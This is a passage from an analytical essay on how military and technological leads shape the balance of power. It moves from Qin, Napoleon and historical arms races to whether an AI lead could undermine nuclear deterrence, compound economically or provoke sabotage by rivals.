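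Levine and Modica attribute the exceptions to *outsiders*, powers that could intervene in a region but were hard to attack in return. England had only about 8 per cent of continental Europe's population, but the sea limited how many troops an invader could land at once, much as a mountain pass would have done. England repeatedly intervened in continental wars, always on the weaker side. A state behind such a barrier can therefore help keep others independent, even if they have no barrier of their own.

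The 2022 model makes this argument more precise. Outsiders reduce an aggressor's chance of conquest and raise the chance of a revolt against a state that already rules everything. When military elites govern both societies, the strength of the outsiders alone determines whether there is one state or two most of the time. Fortifications and α, which has a similar role to decisiveness, affect conquest and revolt equally, so their effects cancel out.

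Levine and Modica compared the model with 15 long periods in the history of India, China and Europe. They judged outsiders to be weak in four of these periods, and a single state ruled in all four. Outsiders were strong in the other eleven, and several states coexisted in all of these except China under the Sui and Tang dynasties.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because it rests on few cases, which Levine and Modica classified themselves. They also think the model stops applying in the sixteenth century, when Europeans became outsiders to the rest of the world and had no reason to keep other regions divided. Others attribute Europe's many states to its terrain, which they consider easier to defend than China's. Levine and Modica reply that terrain can't explain India.

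Many scholars of international relations think military competition naturally leads to a balance of power. Levine and Modica say their data contradict this, and cite a 2007 study by Wohlforth and colleagues that reached the same conclusion from much earlier periods.

### Qin and Napoleon

The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another in about ten years, finishing in 221 BCE, when Levine and Modica's count for China begins. The rivals had allied against Qin several times in the previous century, but they also fought one another, and Qin broke up their alliances with bribes and separate deals. Qi, the last to fall, stood aside while Qin conquered the other five, then surrendered almost without a fight.

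Geography helped Qin when its enemies did unite. In 247 BCE an army from five states drove Qin's troops back to the Hangu Pass, the eastern gateway to Qin's homeland, but didn't get through. Although an earlier alliance had broken through in 296 BCE, this time the pass let Qin survive a defeat when its rivals together might have been strong enough to destroy it.

Napoleon also fought many of his opponents separately. He defeated Austria in 1805, Prussia in 1806 and Austria again in 1809, and both countries had to supply troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812. After he lost most of his army there, Prussia and then Austria joined Russia, Britain and Sweden against him. In October 1813 the allies beat him at Leipzig with more than 300,000 soldiers against about 200,000, and entered Paris the following spring.

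This alliance formed late but in time, because Napoleon had conquered neither Britain nor Russia. The sea protected Britain, which could pay its allies to keep fighting, whereas Qin's rivals had no such ally beyond Qin's reach. The armies that pursued Napoleon could also advance on France along a broad front, so no single pass protected him as the Hangu Pass had protected Qin. But the outcome also depended on his mistakes. Austria and Prussia were still nominally his allies when he marched into Russia, and they might have remained so if his army had come back intact.

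## Can a leader in technology raise the limit, and what follows for AI developers?

The Hangu Pass protected Qin because its enemies had no way to widen it. Technology sometimes has the same effect as widening a pass. Aircraft fly over the mountains, and longer-ranged guns let more attackers fire at the same defenders. A poorer party that has paid for a sufficient defence then needs a larger one.

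### A limit that grows

Suppose θ is 1, an attacker always has enough resources to reach the effect limit K, and the defender can produce half of K. The defender is unsafe today. If its resources grow by 5 per cent a year and the limit grows by 2 per cent, the defender reaches the limit after about 24 years and is safe from then on.

| Yearly growth of the limit | Years until the defender is safe (θ = 1) | Years until the defender is safe (θ = 1.5) |
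|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 6 |
| 2% | 24 | 10 |
| 4% | 72 | 30 |
| 5% or more | never | never |

The attacker's wealth doesn't affect these figures, because the attacker can buy weapons up to the limit in every case. A poor country in this position should worry more about its neighbour's research than about its neighbour's economic growth.

A defender can also lose safety it already has. Let the limit be 100, the attacker's production 200, the defender's production 50 and θ 3. The defence is worth 150 and the attacker can use only 100, so the defence holds. Now let both economies grow by 5 per cent a year, which keeps their relative wealth constant, and let the limit grow by 10 per cent. After about nine years the usable attack is larger than the defence, and the defender falls. After about 15 years the limit exceeds the attacker's production, and the attacker's four-to-one lead counts in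 full.

Some new weapons instead help the poorer side by raising θ or the defender's limit, as machine guns did for troops in trenches.

### When only the leader has the new weapon

The defender's position is worse if only the leader has the invention. Suppose both sides had a limit of 100, θ is 1.5, and the defender has 100 units, worth 150 of the leader's. A new missile then raises the leader's limit to 200. A leader with more than 150 units wins. The defender has already reached its own limit, so buying more of its old weapons won't help, and it has no sufficient defence until it copies the missile or finds a counter to it.

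Copying the missile may not restore a country's safety either. Once both limits are 200, a sufficient defence takes about 133 units, twice as many as before, so a country that can afford only 100 remains unsafe.

The leader also needs time to build a new weapon in quantity after inventing it. If it can add 20 of the new missiles a year to the 100 old units it can already use, its attack exceeds 150 units after two and a half years. A rival that copies the missile within two years and then adds 14 units a year stays ahead of the attack throughout, but one that takes four years to copy it is exposed for at least a year and a half.

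### Races in quantity and races in quality

The American political scientist Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, thought such exposure was rare. He distinguished races in quantity, where states build more of the weapons they have, from races in quality, where they replace those weapons with better ones. He compared a race in quantity to a marathon, which the side with more resources and determination wins. In a race in quality, each invention starts a new sprint from a new starting line, so the side that was behind gets another chance.

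His best example is the naval rivalry between Britain and France. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line and France had 45. France then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. By 1861 Britain had 53 of these afloat and France had 35, but France had meanwhile begun to build ironclads. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, by 19 ironclads to 13, close to the three-to-two ratio at which the rivalry had started. Inventions twice let the poorer navy match or overtake Britain's, but each time British industry restored its lead.

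Huntington concluded that a leader should introduce an invention itself if its rivals are about to. Britain did so with the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Britain led Germany 63 to 26 in older battleships, but by 1908 it had authorised only 12 of the new type to Germany's nine. Even so, Germany never exceeded 64 per cent of British strength in the new ships, and Huntington thought Germany would have done better had Britain waited.

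How much a fresh start helps the weaker side depends on whether the ratio or the gap decides battles. A navy that builds three ships a year against its rival's two is ahead by three to two after one year and after ten, but the gap grows from one ship to ten. If the gap matters, as in Hirshleifer's difference form, frequent inventions help the weaker side by keeping the gap small. If the ratio matters, an invention only removes any advantage the stronger side had from its old ships.

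Huntington also argued that nobody keeps a monopoly on an invention for long. Separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and a weapon takes so many years to get from design to mass production that rivals hear of it before then. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after, which is good evidence for his argument about the weapons of his day. But the part about production delays would weaken if automated production let a leader build an arsenal in months.

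Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, took the danger of a sudden shift more seriously than Huntington did. She argued that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, had it succeeded, might have devalued the Soviet nuclear arsenal and put the United States in a dominant position. On this view, superpowers race for better technology because one success could matter more than years of building weapons. The two accounts are compatible, since Huntington described what usually happened and Koubi described what a state could gain or lose in the unusual case.

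### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

The unusual case that worries some analysts now is a first strike that destroys a nuclear deterrent. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to carry one out. Govind Pimpale is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He lists six things that an attacker has to do at the same time:

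- stop the enemy from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy all its silos
- intercept the missiles that survive
- overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept these out of reach. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten for the leading country. Radar satellites could look for submarine wakes and follow mobile launchers. Laser-equipped satellites could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then trail them. Missiles accurate to within a few metres could destroy silos with small warheads. He estimates that such a strike would kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which might make a government more willing to order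 it.

Pimpale's evidence on cost comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. AI could do much of both. But even if both became free, the other 31 to 51 per cent would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper parts and assembly, which Pimpale argues is possible. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand, and most of the difference is research and testing. He also expects larger savings on military products, which carry more paperwork and need staff with security clearances. This is plausible for some components, but two companies' accounts are not enough evidence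 that it holds for whole weapons.

Pimpale's argument about interceptors assumes a hundredfold cut in cost, but he forecasts only a tenfold cut. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, and AI lowers the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. After a tenfold cut, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and the defence would still fail Nitze's criterion by a wide margin.

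But a leader may not need a favourable ratio if its first strike leaves few missiles to intercept. Against five surviving missiles, about 45 interceptors reduce the expected number of hits to 0.01. On the CBO's figures for Golden Dome, keeping 45 orbital interceptors within reach of a launch site would require about 17,500 in orbit, at a cost of about $1.7 trillion over 20 years. If the cost fell tenfold, it would be $170 billion, which the United States could easily afford. So the claim depends much more on whether the attacker can find nearly all the missiles before it strikes than on the price of interceptors.

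It is hard to be confident that all five practical tasks on the list would succeed. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be 59 per cent. Good interceptors can make up for some failures elsewhere, but not for a failure to find a submarine with a hundred warheads. Nobody can launch thousands of satellites in secret, so the other side would have years to respond.

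Pimpale considers three responses open to the weaker country. It can build more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, though each may cost it more than the leader spends to counter it. It can try to close the gap in AI or hold the leader back. It can also propose a treaty, but the leader has little reason to sign because only the weaker side would gain. He warns that well before any strike became possible, fear of one might push governments to enlarge their arsenals, allow themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching at the first warning.

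Sam Winter-Levy argues the opposite in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He says that as long as nuclear deterrence survives, even very large economic and military gains from AI won't necessarily let one state dominate another that has nuclear weapons. But he agrees that if AI did undermine deterrence, it could give one state unrivalled power to coerce others. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether AI could undermine deterrence through its effects on submarines, sensors and interceptors.

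### How large a lead is decisive?

Writers on AI often describe such an outcome with the term *decisive strategic advantage*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, under which a party has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Because the definition includes "other advantages", wealth, persuasion and anything else that gets the same result without a war also count.

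People who want their own country to win the race tend to use milder language. The same essay contrasts Bostrom's term with "robust military superiority", a phrase used by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who presented it as one source of leverage for the United States alongside economic ones. A country can have military superiority over a rival without having what Bostrom describes, because it may still be unable to overcome the rival's defence or nuclear deterrent.

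### From a better model to power over others

These terms were made for states, but most of the leading AI developers are companies. A company can lead in market share, in the capability of its systems, or in its power to coerce, and these kinds of lead are easy to confuse.

Market share is weak evidence of the other two. A developer may have most of the customers because its product is cheap or comes with an office suite, even if a rival with few customers has a better model. Many uses also have something like an effect limit. Once a model reads invoices without mistakes, a more capable one can't read them any better, so the customer chooses on price.

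Capability can lead to coercive power, but only if it changes a contest with others. In the two-party model, a better AI system might make weapons cheaper (a higher R), open new ways to attack (a higher K_A) or make defences less effective (a lower θ). If it changes none of these, the lead brings profit and prestige but no ability to defeat anyone. Even cheaper weapons don't help an attacker that could already reach its limit, such as an intruder who has found every flaw in a program.

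A company is also subject to a government, which can send inspectors, forbid exports or cut off the electricity. A developer would have to be able to defeat that government, or win it over, before it could dominate anyone in the sense used here.

### Does a lead in AI compound?

In a race in quality, each new invention should erase the leader's advantage. AI may be different if the best system helps to build the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how strong this feedback is. They asked when AI would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", where progress keeps speeding up even if developers stop adding researchers and computing power.

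Cunningham and colleagues start from two rough trends. Training methods have tripled in efficiency each year, so a developer needs a third of the computation for the same result, and the inputs to research have also roughly tripled each year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models, a tripling of efficiency is worth about 7 points. If each point made AI research 15 per cent more productive, seven points would nearly triple productivity, about enough to replace the yearly tripling of inputs. The threshold for progress to keep its pace without growing inputs is therefore about 15 per cent a point. Using engineers' reports about their own work, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points would raise productivity by less than a factor of two, and progress would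 slow if the inputs stopped growing.

They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its result depends heavily on its assumptions. If research inputs had grown fourfold a year, the threshold would be about 19 per cent. But the 9 per cent has been rising. In one survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a figure of about four for one of its 2026 models. Such answers are hard to interpret, and a shortage of computing power, data or human judgement could limit the feedback. On this evidence, AI research is not yet speeding itself up without help, but the margin is small enough that it could do so fairly soon.

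If everyone progressed faster, the same delay would leave followers with a smaller share of the leader's capability, though faster progress would not by itself lengthen the delay. If capability doubles every year, a rival that is six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, the same rival has 25 per cent.

Whether the delay itself shrinks depends on how fast followers can copy the leader. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives recent examples of copying. OpenAI's announcement of its model o1 included a graph that made similar systems much easier to build, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its model R1. Customers can also train their own systems on the answers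 of a model they pay to use. In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that spying and leaks happen at a human pace. If the leader moved a hundred times faster than now and copying still took six months, followers would be 50 years of ordinary progress behind. This objection is serious if only the leader has fast AI, but followers with decent systems of their own could use them to copy faster.

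Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, modelled both tendencies together. Two blocs have AI that can replace human workers, and one starts ahead. Better technology leads to wider use, wider use yields experience that improves the technology, and income pays for more hardware. Copying and market saturation pull the other way. When hardware is plentiful, the lead widens if

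βρ > λ_x λ_z

where β is how much use improves technology, ρ is how much better technology spreads use, and the two λs are the rates at which leads in technology and in use would fade on their own. With β and ρ at 0.9 and both leads fading at 0.2 a year, the left side is 0.81 and the right 0.04, so the lead grows. With β at 0.05, ρ at 0.1 and fading at 0.25, the two sides are 0.005 and about 0.06, and the follower catches up. A lead can therefore compound without any AI that improves itself. If the lead in technology feeds on itself directly, it can compound more easily still.

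Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with values drawn at random. The blocs converged in only about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusts, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. How often the blocs diverged depends largely on the ranges he chose, so these shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't offer them as forecasts. He let β and ρ take any value from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the right side of the inequality can't exceed about 0.11 when leads fade. More than 60 per cent of his draws also assumed that a lead in technology reinforces itself, and 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps came from those draws. The model is more useful for identifying the conditions under which leads grow or fade, though nobody has yet measured β or ρ.

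### Outgrowing everyone else

Economic growth might let a country dominate without weapons. In an essay, Forethought asks whether a country that leads in AI could grow to make up most of the world economy. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which raises output further, and the growth rate may rise with the size of the economy.

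Suppose a country's yearly growth rate is a tenth of a percentage point for each unit of its output. A country with 60 units grows at 6 per cent at first, and one with 40 grows at 4 per cent. After ten years they have 150 and 67 units, and after fifteen they have 600 and 100. The larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent without any hostile act.

Forethought's most damaging objections to its own argument concern trade and copying. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the rest of the world could band together against a leader with a quarter of world output, the current US share. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others. Forethought thinks an AI leader could reach that share, since Britain's rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The leader would then have to keep its technology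 from spreading, even though its own companies would have strong reasons to sell abroad and most of the world's factories and workers would be in other countries. Forethought doubts that the United States would make that effort against fellow democracies. It thinks a group of allies is more likely to try to outgrow authoritarian states, or a small group to do so after a coup.

A company would find it harder. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would pass the rest of the world in nine months. If it doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after AI matches human workers, the company would need nearly nine years. Rivals would probably have caught up in AI by then, and governments would have had plenty of time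 to step in. Forethought later added a note to the essay saying that the faster case is more plausible than its author had first thought.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a country with nearly all the world's output would dominate the rest. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects growth of tens of per cent a year to give the leader millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If two countries started equally rich and one grew by 30 per cent a year while the other grew by 3 per cent, the first would be ten times as rich as the second after a decade.

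But wealth of that kind only raises R_A, which doesn't threaten a neighbour that already has a sufficient defence. Outgrowing the world leads to military domination only if the leader also raises the limit, and a leader growing that fast probably could. If the limit doubled every year while the neighbour grew by 5 per cent, a neighbour that started with twice the arms it needed would no longer have enough after about 13 months. The leader could also pressure countries that depend on it for medicines, chips or AI services by refusing to sell to them, and military defences don't protect against that.

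### Cheap weapons in many hands, and sabotage

Some people conclude that advanced AI is safer with one owner than with many. They reason that if AI makes destructive weapons cheap and no defence works against them, everyone's safety depends on the least careful owner. Suppose each owner has a 1 per cent chance a year of using such a weapon. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is 18 per cent with two owners and 63 per cent with ten.

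The usual answer is that defences adapt. If defenders learned to stop nine attacks in ten, the risk with ten owners would fall to about 10 per cent. Defences have adapted to some threats, as when Mozilla redesigned part of Firefox and closed off a whole type of attack. But adapting takes time, and a defence that came five years after the weapon would be too late for whoever was attacked first. Leaving the weapon with a single owner is also dangerous, because that owner would dominate everyone else. Whether one owner or many would be more dangerous depends on how soon a defence could follow, which will differ between, say, a computer virus and a biological one.

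Parties that are behind may act before they know whether the leader can raise the limit. Pimpale mentions several ways to hold a leader back, including disrupting its supply of equipment, corrupting its training data and sabotaging its training runs. Bombing data centres would also work but would probably start a war. Sabotage is attractive to a poorer party because it can cost far less than catching up. Forethought notes that a leading company might use cyberattacks too, to keep its rivals behind.

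When the follower acts matters more than how forcefully it acts. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts only once the leader's income is five times its own. Where the lead in technology was self-reinforcing, even a strong effort to deny the leader hardware and slow its research prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of cases, and otherwise delayed it by about a year. Late action worked considerably better where the lead came from wider use and reinvestment. Pimpale likewise expects sabotage to fail once the leader has trained good enough systems.

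This gives a follower a reason to strike early, before it can know whether the lead would have faded. Huntington described the same pressure on the leader. Admiral Tirpitz, who built the German fleet before the First World War, expected it to pass through a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy it while it was still weak. Britain never seriously considered doing so, although careless talk in London alarmed the Germans for years. Huntington thought war was most likely just before one side overtook the other, and least likely once a long race had settled into a routine. An AI rivalry that kept speeding up might never reach that routine.
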